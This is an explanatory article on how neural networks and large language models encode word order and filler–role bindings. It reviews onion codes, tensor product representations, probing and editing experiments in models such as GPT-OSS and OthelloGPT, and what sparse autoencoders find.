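Each step down the table adds b − a to the vector, so any weighted sum of the vector's entries changes by the same amount at each step. A threshold on such a sum can separate the top two rows from the bottom two, which identifies the first item, but it can't separate the first and third rows from the second and fourth. A linear probe therefore can't identify the second item, even though the vector determines it.

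For longer lists, each item's size can be a fixed fraction of the one before. The toy model in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) uses a fraction of 0.4. The sizes are 1, 0.4, 0.16 and so on, and those after the first add up to less than 0.4/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.67. The first item therefore stays the largest even if all the later ones are the same symbol. This works for any fraction below a half.

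They found evidence of such a code in recurrent networks trained to repeat lists of up to nine items, drawn from 30 symbols. To find out how a network stored a list, they edited its vector and checked whether the decoder then produced the intended list. The first type of edit treats each position as having its own dimensions, possibly after a rotation, and copies those dimensions from another list's vector. The second is a variant that does this for each pair of neighbouring items. The third subtracts the old symbol's vector and adds the new one's, both scaled according to position. The table shows how often each type worked.

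| Edit | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dimensions for each position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Separate dimensions for each pair of neighbours | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scaled symbol vectors | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

In the two smallest networks, only the scaled vectors worked. Csordás and colleagues suggest that these networks lacked space. Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, too many to give each a clearly separate direction in 64 dimensions, whereas a code that marks position by size needs only 30 directions. The scaled edit is weaker evidence about the large networks, because it can scale each entry of the vector differently and so approximate a code that uses different entries for different positions.

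Csordás and colleagues call these codes *onion representations*, because the decoder peels off one layer at a time. It produces the largest item, receives that item back as its next input, and removes it from the vector, which leaves the next item as the largest. In the 64-unit networks, a linear probe reading the whole list at once succeeded 1% of the time, and a nonlinear one 4%. A probe that removed the items one by one succeeded 97% of the time. The researchers also trained 64-unit networks whose decoders did not receive their own output. These networks stored the lists differently, and a linear probe could read 89% of the lists.

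The 2024 paper presents the onion code as a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every concept has its own direction or set of dimensions. The onion code is still a sum with an interaction between filler and role, so it is not a counterexample to additive codes in general. Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, point out that it is a compressed tensor product representation. McCoy and colleagues' recurrent networks also had 64 units and decoders that received their own output, so they may have stored position partly as size. DISCOVER would fit them well whether or not they did.

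Size may also be only part of the code. Momeni and colleagues studied a recurrent network with 128 units that repeats English words sound by sound. Later sounds changed its vector less, as in an onion code, but the direction for a given sound also rotated steadily with position. Edits that combined shrinking with rotation produced the intended made-up word 72% of the time, against 63% for the onion edit, and most of the gain came at later positions. They tested only one trained network, so it is unclear how common this combination is.

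### When size also has to show strength

A letter is either in a list or not, so the size of its vector can record its position. Features in a language model, however, can be present to different degrees. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gives two conditions for a representation to be linear: adding vectors combines features, and scaling a vector changes the feature's intensity. The onion code meets the first condition but not the second, because it uses scaling to record position.

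Suppose we multiply each item's vector by its strength as well as by its positional factor of 2 or 1. The list a, b with both strengths equal to 1 has the vector 2a + b. Now take the list b, a, where b has strength ½ and a has strength 2. Its vector is

2 × ½b + 1 × 2a = 2a + b,

so no readout can distinguish the two lists. The code can represent both order and strength if strengths vary by less than a factor of two. With strengths between 0.8 and 1.2, for example, a first item has a coefficient between 1.6 and 2.4 and a second item one between 0.8 and 1.2, so the ranges do not overlap.

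This also affects attempts to change a network's behaviour by strengthening a feature. Multiplying the a part of a + 2b by four gives 4a + 2b, which is twice the vector for the list a, b, so the edit moves a from second place to first. In a code with a separate direction for each role, lengthening the vector for "a in second place" would leave a in second place.

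## Sentences in the vectors of large language models

Unlike most of the small networks in the list experiments, a large language model doesn't have to pack its input into one vector, because later layers can use every token vector. One of those vectors may still represent a whole sentence, and if it does, we can ask whether it records which word fills each role or only which words the sentence contains.

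The vector at the full stop is the natural place to look for a representation of a sentence. In most language models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so this is the first vector that can reflect the entire sentence.

### Reading a sentence back from its full stop

McCoy and colleagues took the full stop's vector from seven language models with public weights, including GPT-2-XL, Llama-3.1-8b and Gemma-3-27b. They used five layers of each model, from the first to the last. For each layer they trained a decoder, a small transformer, to reproduce the sentence from this vector alone.

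The simplest sentences had the form "The spy helped the poet", with 80 occupations and 16 verbs in every combination. Each pair of different nouns therefore occurred in both orders, and a decoder with access only to the bag of words could get about half of the sentences right. The trained decoders got all of them right, in every model and at every layer, so the vectors encode more than the bag of words.

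A sum with three roles reproduces this result. The researchers fitted the formula from the list experiments with the roles subject, verb and object, then gave the computed vectors to the same decoders, which again made no mistakes. But in these sentences the subject is always the second word and the object always the fifth. The roles "second word" and "fifth word" would fit equally well, so the experiment can't show which kind of role the models use.

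Longer sentences distinguish position from syntactic role. One example is "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer", and others had relative clauses or passive verbs. The decoders typically reproduced more than half of these sentences word for word. McCoy and colleagues then found that the bidirectional roles from the list experiments, which depend only on position, fitted much better than syntactic roles, which give a word's path through the grammatical analysis of the sentence, such as "adjective of the subject of the main verb".

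This result might have come from the decoder, which had to produce the words in order. So the researchers trained new decoders to write out the grammatical analysis instead, either as nested phrases or as links between words. Position still fitted best. A decoder can derive the grammar from the ordered words, and these decoders apparently did. The full stop's vector seems to hold the words in order more than an analysis of their grammar.

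The decoders also did better on the computed vectors than on the real ones. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, they reproduced 96% of the complex sentences from the computed vectors and 71% from the real ones. McCoy and colleagues infer that the real vectors contain the sum in a noisy form, and that the formula removes the noise. That is plausible, but the formula is given the correct words in their correct positions. The 96% therefore measures how well the decoder reads a clean sum, and the 71% is the better guide to what it can recover from GPT-OSS.

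Zhang and McCoy measured how much of the full stop's vector such a sum accounts for. Their sentences all followed the pattern "the actor will see the chef". A sum with subject, verb and object roles explained more than 60% of the variance in three language models and more than 90% in three embedding models, which are trained to represent a whole text as one vector. Only three words varied between sentences, so whatever the sum missed in the language models must depend on particular combinations of those words, unless the fitting procedure failed to find the best sum. Linear probes still identified the subject, verb and object with high accuracy.

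### Replacing the vectors inside GPT-OSS

A separate decoder can extract information that the language model never uses. In their next experiment, McCoy and colleagues therefore used GPT-OSS itself instead of a decoder. They gave it six tasks: arithmetic problems such as 7 + −6 × 3, syllogisms, short Python programs whose output it had to predict, and three ways of rewriting an English sentence (from active to passive, from past to present tense, and from statement to question). GPT-OSS solved 76% of the syllogisms, 94% of the passive conversions and more than 96% of the problems in each of the other tasks.

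The researchers then replaced the input's token vectors at every layer with vectors computed from the formula. They kept the original vectors only for the instructions and worked examples, which were the same for every input. GPT-OSS had to produce its answer from these replacements.

This time they compared five hypotheses about what each token vector contains. The table shows what the vector at *helped* in "The spy helped the poet" would contain under each hypothesis.

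| Role scheme | Contents of the vector at *helped* |
|---|---|
| Bag of words | *the*, *spy* and *helped*, all with the same role |
| Position, own word only | *helped*, with its position |
| Position, all words so far | *the*, *spy* and *helped*, each with its position |
| Task role, own word only | *helped* as the main verb |
| Task role, all words so far | *the*, *spy* and *helped*, each with a role that combines its own grammatical place with that of *helped* |

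The last scheme performed best on all six tasks, and its accuracy was never more than 2.4 percentage points below that of GPT-OSS with its own vectors. Since the schemes limited to a token's own word did worse, a token vector in GPT-OSS must hold information about more than that word. On the language tasks, the scheme that used the positions of all words so far did almost as well as the best one.

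The task roles came from rules that the researchers wrote for each task, so the formula was given a correct analysis of every input. Its success therefore doesn't explain how GPT-OSS arrives at such an analysis. As with the lists, a good fit also doesn't show that the network uses all these roles.

### Moving a word to another role

If a vector is a sum of filler–role terms, we can change the sentence it represents by subtracting one term and adding another. For example, we can edit the vector for "The economists stopped the polite tourists" by subtracting the term for *polite* as an adjective of the object and adding the term for *polite* as an adjective of the subject. If GPT-OSS's task is to change the sentence to the present tense, it should now answer "The polite economists stop the tourists".

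McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit, with 100 trials of each, and on average 90.3% of the trials produced the intended answer. The table gives some of the results.

| Edit | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one number with another | Arithmetic | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers | Arithmetic | 97.8% |
| Replace an element of a list | Python | 99% |
| Move a letter from one list to another | Python | 95.0% |
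| Move an adjective from object to subject | Present tense | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | Present tense | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | Present tense | 95.8% |

Some of these edits test binding more directly than others. If *polite* is the only adjective in the sentence, moving it doesn't require a filler–role interaction. A code with one term for *polite* and a separate term for "the subject has an adjective" could represent the new sentence, because there is no other adjective to confuse it with. Swapping two numbers is a true role swap, but GPT-OSS has a separate vector for each number, so part of the swap consists of replacing the number in each vector.

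The adjective edits might also work by changing only the word's position in the sequence. To test this, the researchers used pairs of edits like these:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

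Both edits move *popular* from fifth to eighth place. But the first moves it from a phrase attached to the subject into the object, and the second moves it from the object into a phrase attached to the object. If only position mattered, the vector for one edit should work on the other sentence. Edits applied to the matching sentence succeeded 94% to 100% of the time. With prepositional phrases, as in these examples, mismatched edits succeeded at most 7% of the time. With relative clauses the results were less clear, and one kind of mismatched edit succeeded 61% of the time. So GPT-OSS uses grammatical structure in these tasks, although position described the full stop's vector better.

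### Why one token is enough to change a word

According to the best-fitting scheme, a word contributes to its own vector and the vector of every later token. Changing *spy* to *astronaut* in "The spy helped the poet" therefore means editing the vectors at *spy*, *helped*, *the*, *poet* and the full stop. McCoy and colleagues also tried editing only the target word's own vector. This worked almost as well as the complete edit for replacing one word with another, but substantially less well for moving a word to another role.

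A likely reason is that GPT-OSS can copy a noun into its answer from the noun's own vector, so an outdated trace of *spy* at the full stop does little harm. But when an edit moves *polite* by changing only its own vector, that vector marks the word as an adjective of the subject, while the vectors of later words still mark it as an adjective of the object. GPT-OSS then has to answer from contradictory vectors.

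McCoy and colleagues conclude that a word's identity is encoded mainly in its own vector, while structure is spread over several vectors. The failed edits show that the other vectors matter for structure, but the word's own vector may also encode its role.

### Active and passive sentences

Denning and colleagues came to a less favourable view of language models. They asked whether the models represent thematic roles, the parts that people and things play in an event. The agent performs an action and the patient undergoes it. Thematic roles differ from the grammatical roles of subject and object, because the subject of a passive sentence is the patient.

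Their first experiment started from 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author", in which either person could plausibly have acted. Each had four variants:

| Variant | Agent and patient | Voice | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attorney rescued the writer | Same | Same | Near-synonyms |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | Same | Different | Same, plus *was* and *by* |
| The author saved the lawyer | Swapped | Same | Same |
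| The attorney was rescued by the writer | Swapped | Different | Near-synonyms, plus *was* and *by* |

The researchers tested the smallest GPT-2, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, Persimmon with 8 billion, and BERT, an older model in which a token's vector can depend on the tokens both before and after it. They compared the vectors at the full stop, or in BERT at a special token that stands for the whole text. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.

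In all four models, "The author saved the lawyer", which has the opposite meaning to the original, had a vector closer to the original's than "The author was saved by the lawyer" did. The z-scores for this difference were 8.34 in BERT, 8.23 in GPT-2, 6.86 in Llama 2 and 7.14 in Persimmon; values above 2 are unlikely to arise by chance. These figures are for the last layer, but the pattern held across layers.

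Denning and colleagues also asked 117 participants to rate the similarity of sentence pairs from 1 (completely different) to 100 (identical). The participants, by contrast, rated the passive version as more similar to the original than the swapped version (z = 9.27). They rated the swapped version as no more similar to the original than the variant that changed the wording, roles and voice together.

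### How similarity can miss a role

A bag of words would produce the same ranking as the four models. The swapped sentence has exactly the words of the original, so its similarity would be 1, while the passive sentence adds *was* and *by*. But a vector that records the agent perfectly can produce this ranking too. Suppose that the first entry stands for the words the sentences share, the second for the voice and the third for the agent:

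- "The lawyer saved the author" has the vector (4, 2, 1).
- "The author saved the lawyer" has the vector (4, 2, −1).
- "The author was saved by the lawyer" has the vector (4, −2, 1).

The cosine similarity of the first two vectors is (16 + 4 − 1)/21, or about 0.90, and that of the first and third is (16 − 4 + 1)/21, or about 0.62. The swapped sentence is much closer to the first, yet the sign of the third entry always identifies the agent, so a linear probe could read the agent without error. The ranking depends only on whether the entry for voice or the entry for agent is larger in magnitude.

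The first experiment therefore shows that roles make up a small part of these vectors compared with voice and wording, but it does not rule out that the vectors encode them. Denning and colleagues recognised that a small group of neurons might carry the roles, and designed a second experiment to look for such a group.

### Twelve ways to say who gave the milk

The second experiment used 1,200 sentences about giving, in 12 grammatical structures. The man is the agent in both "The man gave the woman the milk" and "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man", and each structure also had a version with the man and the woman swapped. A rule such as "look for *by* and reverse the nouns" no longer works for all 12.

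Overall similarity again depended mostly on grammar. GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon gave slightly more similar vectors to pairs of sentences with the same roles when the two sentences differed in one grammatical feature, such as voice. This effect disappeared in all three models when the sentences differed in two or three features, and BERT never showed it. People rated pairs with the same roles as more similar in all these cases.

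The researchers then trained linear classifiers to decide whether two sentences had the same or opposite roles, using the difference between their vectors. They trained each classifier on ten structures and tested it on the other two, for all 66 pairs of test structures. Accuracy was below 60% for most layers, compared with 50% for guessing. The best layer was layer 5 of GPT-2, at about 63%, but its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which structures it was tested on. As a rough human benchmark, 70.3% of participants gave higher ratings to pairs with the same roles.

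These classifiers had a harder task than identifying the agent. In the three-entry example, subtracting one sentence's vector from another's leaves 0 in the third entry if the agents are the same, and 2 or −2 if they are opposite, depending on which sentence comes first. No single threshold separates 0 from both 2 and −2, which is the exclusive-or problem again. If the order of subtraction is unrelated to the answer, a linear classifier can get at most 75% of such pairs right on average, however clearly each vector encodes the agent.

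Accuracy was far above 75% for some choices of test structures, so the order, or something that went with it, must have helped there. It is hard to tell how much of the low accuracy elsewhere comes from the vectors and how much from the comparison. But the results are evidence against a strong, simple signal for the agent that works the same way across all 12 structures.

Roles were clearer in BERT's attention heads, the components that determine how much each token takes from the vectors of the others. Denning and colleagues gave their classifier ten attention weights per sentence, all between the verb and the nouns. With weights from the best of BERT's 144 heads, the classifier was 79% accurate, and its accuracy hardly changed with the number of grammatical differences between the sentences. In most of the 12 structures, the verb and the direct object (*the milk*) both attended more to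 the agent than to the patient in that head. BERT can therefore pick out the agent, even though the vector for the whole sentence contains little information about it. The researchers did not test whether BERT's predictions depend on this head, and they excluded the other three models because the method requires attention in both directions.

### From word order to agents

The use of newer models can't fully explain the difference between the two studies' results, since both studies include a version of GPT-2. McCoy and colleagues' decoder read "The spy helped the poet" without error from GPT-2-XL's vector for the full stop. Denning and colleagues found that a smaller GPT-2's vectors for the full stop are more similar for two sentences with opposite meanings than for two with the same meaning. These findings can both be true of one vector, as the three-entry example shows.

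The studies also test for different information. A decoder needs the words and their order to write out a sentence, and the permutation argument does not apply to a vector that encodes both. But a vector can encode the full word order of "The author was saved by the lawyer" without representing that the lawyer did the saving. A later layer could work that out from the order and the passive verb, just as the decoders worked out the grammar.

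The difference matters for what a linear probe can find. Take a doctor and a lawyer, one of whom treated the other. Suppose that the vector is a sum of a term for each noun in first or second place and a separate term for the voice. Any weighted sum s of the vector's entries then satisfies

s(doctor first, active) + s(doctor second, passive) = s(doctor first, passive) + s(doctor second, active).

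The doctor is the agent in both sentences on the left and the patient in both on the right. A linear probe can therefore classify at most three of the four correctly, even though the vector determines the agent in every case.

In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested sentences of this kind, along with clefts and other constructions, in Qwen3.6-27B and two versions of Gemma 3. Each noun appeared equally often as agent and patient, and in first and second place. A linear probe on the last token's vector identified the role with 97.5% to 98.9% accuracy. In these models, the vector therefore contains more than separate terms for position and voice.

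The vector at the full stop need not contain an agent role. Bidirectional roles, which fitted that vector best, count a word's position from both ends of the sentence. *Doctor* is the second of five words in "The doctor treated the lawyer" and the second of seven in "The doctor was treated by the lawyer", so a purely positional code could give it different vectors in the two sentences.

A better test of a general agent role is whether a probe works for nouns not in its training data. At the last token, Dawlah and colleagues' probe got only 28.3% right on new pairs of nouns, well below the 50% expected from guessing. They attribute this to the probe's set-up. If the probe learned to distinguish sentences where the doctor is the agent from those where the teacher is, nothing in the vector for a sentence about a driver and a passenger indicates which of them each output should refer to.

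There is no such ambiguity at the noun's own token, where the probe got 59.4% to 64.4% right on new nouns. Perfect accuracy was impossible because the verb comes later in "The doctor treated…" and "The doctor was treated…", so the vector at *doctor* is the same in both. If the probe has to guess whenever the noun comes first, the limit is about 75%. In Qwen, a probe restricted to a few randomly chosen dimensions reached 71.3%, close to that limit, which suggests that the probe on the full vector had overfitted. In the two Gemma models, the restricted probe reached 61.3% and 57.5%. These results are some evidence that these models mark different nouns as agents in a similar way, but much weaker than the evidence that they preserve word order.

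## Feature lists whose entries name a filler in a role

The permutation argument starts from a list of features such as *cats*, *chase* and *dogs*. The most direct reply is to change the list. If the entries for "cats chase dogs" are "cats as subject", "chase as verb" and "dogs as object", then "dogs chase cats" has different entries, and the two sums will normally differ too. Each of these entries is a bound feature, which names a filler in a role.

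The reply is correct. Garg and colleagues' definition of a feature allows entries that name a filler in a role, and if each entry has its own vector, g(f, r) can be any function of filler and role. A network can therefore satisfy the linear representation hypothesis and still represent who chased whom.

### How long the list becomes

A list of bound features needs an entry for every filler in every role. With 50,000 words and the roles subject, verb and object, that is 150,000 entries, or 300,000 if each role can belong to either of two clauses. Real sentences have many more roles. When McCoy and colleagues approximated GPT-OSS's vectors for turning active sentences into passive ones, their most successful scheme had 1,130 roles, which would require 56.5 million entries for 50,000 words. For short Python programs, their most successful scheme had 3,771 roles.

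An activation space may well have room for these filler-in-role features. In Garg and colleagues' result for linear readouts, the number of neurons grows with k² log m, where m is the number of features and k is the number active at once. Binding each word to a role leaves k unchanged, since each word still contributes one feature. Going from 50,000 features to 56.5 million multiplies log m by only about 1.65.

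Learning the vectors is harder. McCoy and colleagues doubt that language models have a separate concept for every word in every position, because the models would have to learn a very large vocabulary of concepts. Zhang and McCoy call the number "hopelessly large". 56.5 million unrelated vectors with 1,000 entries each contain 56.5 billion numbers. Many of the combinations of word and position would also rarely occur in the training text.

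Composing the vectors takes more than 5,000 times fewer numbers. In the formula W(f ⊗ r), with 100 entries for each filler and 50 for each role (the sizes used for GPT-OSS), the fillers take 5 million numbers, the roles 56,500 and the matrix W another 5 million.

This objection counts against a network that stores an unrelated vector for each bound feature, but not against the list itself. "Cats as subject" can be an entry on the list and also have a vector composed from a part for *cats* and a part for *subject*. The sum is the same whether we write it as a list of bound features or as a sum of products. We don't yet know whether the vectors in trained networks are related in this way.

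### The Othello board as 192 directions

In the board game Othello, the list of bound features is short enough to write out in full. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, studied OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer trained on 20 million Othello transcripts. The model receives only a sequence of moves, such as D3 and E3, and predicts which moves are legal next. Its training data contain no picture or description of the board.

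Each of the 64 squares is a role, and its filler is one of three states: a disc belonging to the player whose turn it is, an opponent's disc, or empty. This makes 192 bound features, such as "opponent's disc on D3". A linear probe with one direction for each feature picks the highest-scoring state for every square, and it is right 99% of the time. A single vector of 512 numbers therefore contains nearly the whole board, and a plain list of these features describes the board while preserving which disc is on which square.

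Lee and colleagues then asked whether the 192 directions share parts. Their factored probe works in three steps:

1. A linear map M turns the activation vector into a small matrix B.
2. The probe learns a vector r for each square and a vector f for each state.
3. The score for a state on a square is rᵀBf, which unbinds the square and compares the result with the state.

With 52 entries for each square and two for each state, this probe also reached 99%. It has 56,582 parameters, about 58% of the linear probe's 98,304.

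Two entries per state are enough because only the differences between the three scores affect the answer. For the same reason, the linear probe could use two directions per square instead of three, which would reduce it to 65,536 parameters. The factored probe has about 14% fewer parameters than that, a smaller saving than it has over the three-direction probe.

Lee and colleagues also tried a generic compression of the linear probe, keeping only the dimensions that matter most to its 192 directions. At the factored probe's size, the compressed probe was 85% accurate, and it needed about one and a half times as many parameters to reach 99%. This suggests that organising the directions by square and state works better than generic compression. But the comparison favours the factored probe, because they trained it at its final size and cut the linear probe down only after training.

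In the factored probe, any r and f, together with M, also determine an ordinary direction in activation space, which we can compare with the direction the linear probe learned separately for the same square and state. With 64 entries per square, the two sets of directions were almost identical. Lee and colleagues point out that this is expected, because each square can then have its own dimension and the factored probe is just the linear probe written differently. With 56 entries, the squares have to share dimensions, but the directions were still very similar.

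### Whether the factors come from the network or the probe

The factored probe's accuracy proves little, as one of Lee and colleagues' controls shows. They gave each of the 192 square–state pairs its own random vector and made an artificial activation for each board by adding up its 64 vectors. The 192 vectors have no parts in common, yet the factored probe again reached 99%.

The linear map M lets the probe impose a factorisation on activations that have none. In 512 dimensions, 192 random vectors are almost certain to be linearly independent, and a linear map can send linearly independent vectors to any targets, so M can send each one to the outer product of a square vector and a state vector.

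The learned square vectors are better evidence. For a square with n neighbours on the board, about 60% of the n squares with the most similar vectors were real neighbours, a much higher share than in the controls. The number of rows and columns between squares explained 54% of the variation in their similarity for OthelloGPT, 24% for the random vectors, and 3% for a probe trained on boards with randomly chosen colours. Some of the geometry therefore comes from which boards occur in real games, but OthelloGPT's directions for nearby squares do seem to have something in common.

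Lee and colleagues also edited the activations. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, they computed the change in rfᵀ, mapped it back into activation space and added it at every layer. They then compared the moves OthelloGPT predicted with the legal moves on the altered board. In 1,000 test positions the average number of errors fell almost to zero, even when they altered several squares at once. (They tried many edit strengths for each position, so one fixed strength might do less well.)

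Adding the linear probe's directions worked about as well, so the edits confirm that OthelloGPT uses this information about the board but don't show that it uses separate parts for squares and states. Lee and colleagues do not claim that it does, or that it computes tensor products. They add that the factorisation is not unique, since changing M can undo a change to the square vectors. They also say that a researcher has to know what structure to look for before building the probe.

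### Predicting pairs left out of the fit

A stricter test is to predict the vector of a bound feature from other bound features. Suppose that, among subjects, the vector for *cats* equals the vector for *dogs* plus the one for *birds* minus the one for *fish*. If the network composes its vectors as W(f ⊗ r), and this relation holds between the filler vectors themselves, it holds in every role. We can then work out a vector we have never seen:

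g(cats, object) = g(dogs, object) + g(birds, object) − g(fish, object).

If every bound feature has an unrelated vector, this calculation gives nonsense.

McCoy and colleagues ran a test of this kind with DISCOVER, the method that fits W(f ⊗ r) to a network's vectors. They left certain pairs out of the fit, such as A in first place or C in third, although the network had trained on all the pairs. They then used the fitted formula to compute vectors for lists that contained the missing pairs, and checked whether the network's decoder produced the right list.

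The baseline is how well the formula could do if the network had no systematic binding. Take the list A M C D Q W, and suppose the fit never included A, C or D in the places they have here. The formula can still place M, Q and W. That leaves three letters for three places, which can be filled in six ways, so a guess is right one time in six. With n withheld letter-place pairs the baseline is 1/n!, or 50% for two pairs, 17% for three and 4% for four. A list with one withheld pair is uninformative, because the letter can only go in the one place left.

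The test gave the right result on two artificial encoders. One composed its vectors by tensor products, and the other assigned each letter–position pair its own random vector. The formula fitted both encoders well when the fitting data included every pair. With pairs withheld, it still worked for the tensor product encoder but failed completely for the random one. So the test can detect the kind of code that the factored Othello probe read with 99% accuracy.

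The formula often failed to generalise on its own. If it has a separate dimension for every filler and every role, each outer product contains a single 1, and W becomes a lookup table with an independent vector for each pair. It then fits the pairs it was trained on but contains no information about the others. The researchers therefore added a penalty for using more dimensions, so that the fillers have to share them. The table shows some of the results on the pairs they used to choose the strength of the penalty.

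| Vectors | Withheld pairs | Baseline | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, copying | 2 | 50% | 77% | 98% |
| Bottleneck transformer, interleaving | 2 | 50% | 54% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8b, full stop | 5 | 0.8% | 0% | 90% |
| GPT-OSS, syllogisms | 2 | 50% | 79% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS, arithmetic | 2 | 50% | 8% | 43% |

The penalty makes a large difference for Llama, but it can't make unrelated vectors predictable. It only keeps the formula from leaving out existing relations between the vectors.

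In the final tests, on different withheld pairs, the formula scored well above the baseline in most cases. It failed for the standard transformer that interleaved letters, although it had scored 100% on the pairs used for tuning. It also failed for arithmetic in GPT-OSS and in the first layer of some language models. Arithmetic may be a poor test case because its fillers are just the ten digits, and the fit excluded three of them from each position, which left few others to work out the missing vectors from.

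These results are good evidence that bound features in many trained networks have related vectors. McCoy and colleagues leave open whether the networks also store some pairs as separate units. The test also does not show that a network can compose a vector for a new combination, because every combination tested had appeared in training. In earlier research that McCoy and colleagues cite, networks trained on sentences with *hedgehog* only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may arrange the vectors of familiar combinations in a regular pattern without giving the network a general way to extend it. In word2vec, for example, the vectors for *king*, *queen*, *man* and *woman* fit such a pattern, but if *queen* had never occurred in the training text, its vector would not be in the right place.

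### An address that a sparse autoencoder breaks up

In the Othello and letter experiments, researchers decided in advance which fillers and roles to look for. Sparse autoencoders are supposed to find features without that help, so it matters whether the features they find include bound ones.

*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* (2026) describes a test in a two-layer transformer that answers questions about facts such as "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London." *Investigating Relational Composition*, a write-up by a member of what appears to be the same project, gives the details. Each prompt has five to eight facts, each made up of an entity, a relation, a second entity and a comma. The prompt ends with a relation followed by an entity, the reverse of their order in the facts, and the model must supply the second entity. The reversal keeps the model from succeeding just by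 continuing a repeated pattern. The model answered every test prompt correctly.

At each comma, one attention head in the first layer writes the fact's "address" (its first entity and relation), and another writes the answer. At the question mark, the second layer attends to the comma whose address matches the question and copies the answer from there.

A linear probe identified the address with 100% accuracy. The address vector is also almost a plain sum:

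address ≈ mean + entity part + relation part.

This accounts for 99.8% of the variance between the average vectors of the 1,000 entity–relation pairs. By the theorem about role swaps, a sum of several such addresses would lose which entity goes with which relation. "Alice lives in" plus "Bob works in" would give nearly the same vector as "Alice works in" plus "Bob lives in". The model avoids this by keeping each fact's address at a separate comma, where it combines only one entity and one relation.

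The model also uses the addresses. When the researchers copied the right address onto the wrong fact, the model no longer favored either answer. When they also corrupted the address of the right fact, it switched to the wrong answer.

They then trained sparse autoencoders with 1,024 entries, eight of which could be active at once. These reproduced the activations almost perfectly, and the reconstructions preserved the model's full accuracy on the task. To find out what the entries stood for, the researchers calculated the F1 score of the best entry for each item. F1 combines the share of the item's occurrences that the entry detects with the share of the entry's detections that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

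| Item | Where the autoencoder was trained | Average best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| First entity | Output of the address head | 0.585 |
| Relation | Output of the address head | 0.778 |
| Answer | Combined output of the first layer | 0.958 |
| Whole address | Combined output of the first layer | 0.195 |

The low score for the whole address may not indicate a failure. The address is a sum of two parts, so a good list should have entries for entities and relations instead of whole addresses. If the 1,000 pairs come from 100 entities and ten relations, that means about 110 entries instead of 1,000. A perfect entry for *Alice*, used as a detector for "Alice lives in", would then detect every case but be right only about one time in ten. Its F1 score would be 0.18, almost the same as the score in the table. The scores of 0.585 and 0.778 are stronger evidence of a problem, because the autoencoder did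 not cleanly find even the separate entities and relations where the address was on its own.

Zhang and McCoy got better results for bound features in real language models. They trained sparse autoencoders on vectors for sentences like "the actor will see the chef" and looked for entries that matched 159 bound features, such as "actor as subject". Their score is the probability that an entry is more active when the feature is present than when it is absent, so guessing gives 50%. Ordinary sparse autoencoders scored 94% to 98% for the three language models and 73% to 93% for the three embedding models.

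This score penalizes false alarms less than F1 does when features are rare. There were 77 occupations, so if they were equally common, "actor as subject" was true of one sentence in 77. An entry could be more active on that sentence than on 95% of the others and still give about four false alarms for each correct detection. The two studies therefore don't necessarily conflict. Zhang and McCoy's fixed sentence pattern also keeps the list of bound features unusually short.

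They also built autoencoders directly from a fitted tensor product formula, with one entry for each filler in each role. These matched the bound features at least 94% of the time by the same score. Finding entries for bound features therefore does not show that each one is a separate unit in the network, since the network's code may compose them from fillers and roles.

### Echo features

If a network uses a matrix code such as Ax + By, a sparse autoencoder should list a separate *cats* feature for each role. Wattenberg and Viégas made this prediction in 2024 and call the duplicates echo features. Suppose a vector z = x + Ay represents an ordered pair, where x and y are each a sum of a few vectors from the same set v₁, …, vₘ. Then z is a sum of a few vectors from a set twice as large, which contains every vᵢ and every Avᵢ. The autoencoder receives only examples of z, which don't indicate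 that vᵢ and Avᵢ stand for the same concept. By this reasoning, the Othello probe has 64 echoes of "opponent's disc", one for each square.

Echoes let a plain sum keep the roles, but they complicate other uses of a feature list, because the best direction for predicting a behaviour could be a poor one for changing it. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a layer that adds information about the previous word to each token vector, so that t becomes t + At′, where t′ is the previous word's vector. If v is the direction for a word's own toxicity, a probe for toxic text trained only on a harmless last word such as *the* may learn Av instead of v. Av would predict toxicity well, but subtracting it from every token would remove a toxic word's trace from the next word's vector and leave the toxic word's own toxicity in place.

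Binding by outer products could make the list even longer. If x and y can each contain any of m features, there are m² possible products. Some would be too rare for an autoencoder to find. For example, *inspiring* and *architecture* might each be common enough to get an entry, while *inspiring architecture* is not. Wattenberg and Viégas call such undiscovered features dark matter and describe these arguments as conjectures about idealised cases.

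They also propose a way to look for echoes. If one matrix maps the entry for *cats* in first place to the entry for *cats* in second place, and does the same for *dogs*, *birds* and many others, the entries are probably echoes. The matrix would then help sort the list by filler and role. McCoy and colleagues' success with withheld pairs suggests that such matrices exist for many of the vectors they studied, but they tested a fitted formula, not an autoencoder's entries.

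A code can represent order without giving each position its own directions. *Order by Scale* (2025) reports a small attention-only transformer that represents order by the relative sizes of the vectors in a weighted sum, so both orders use the same features at different strengths. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* (2026) describes autoencoders trained on a model of this kind. Some of their entries carry information in their values, and one of them tracks how much more the model attends to the first input, so recording only which entries are active would miss the order.

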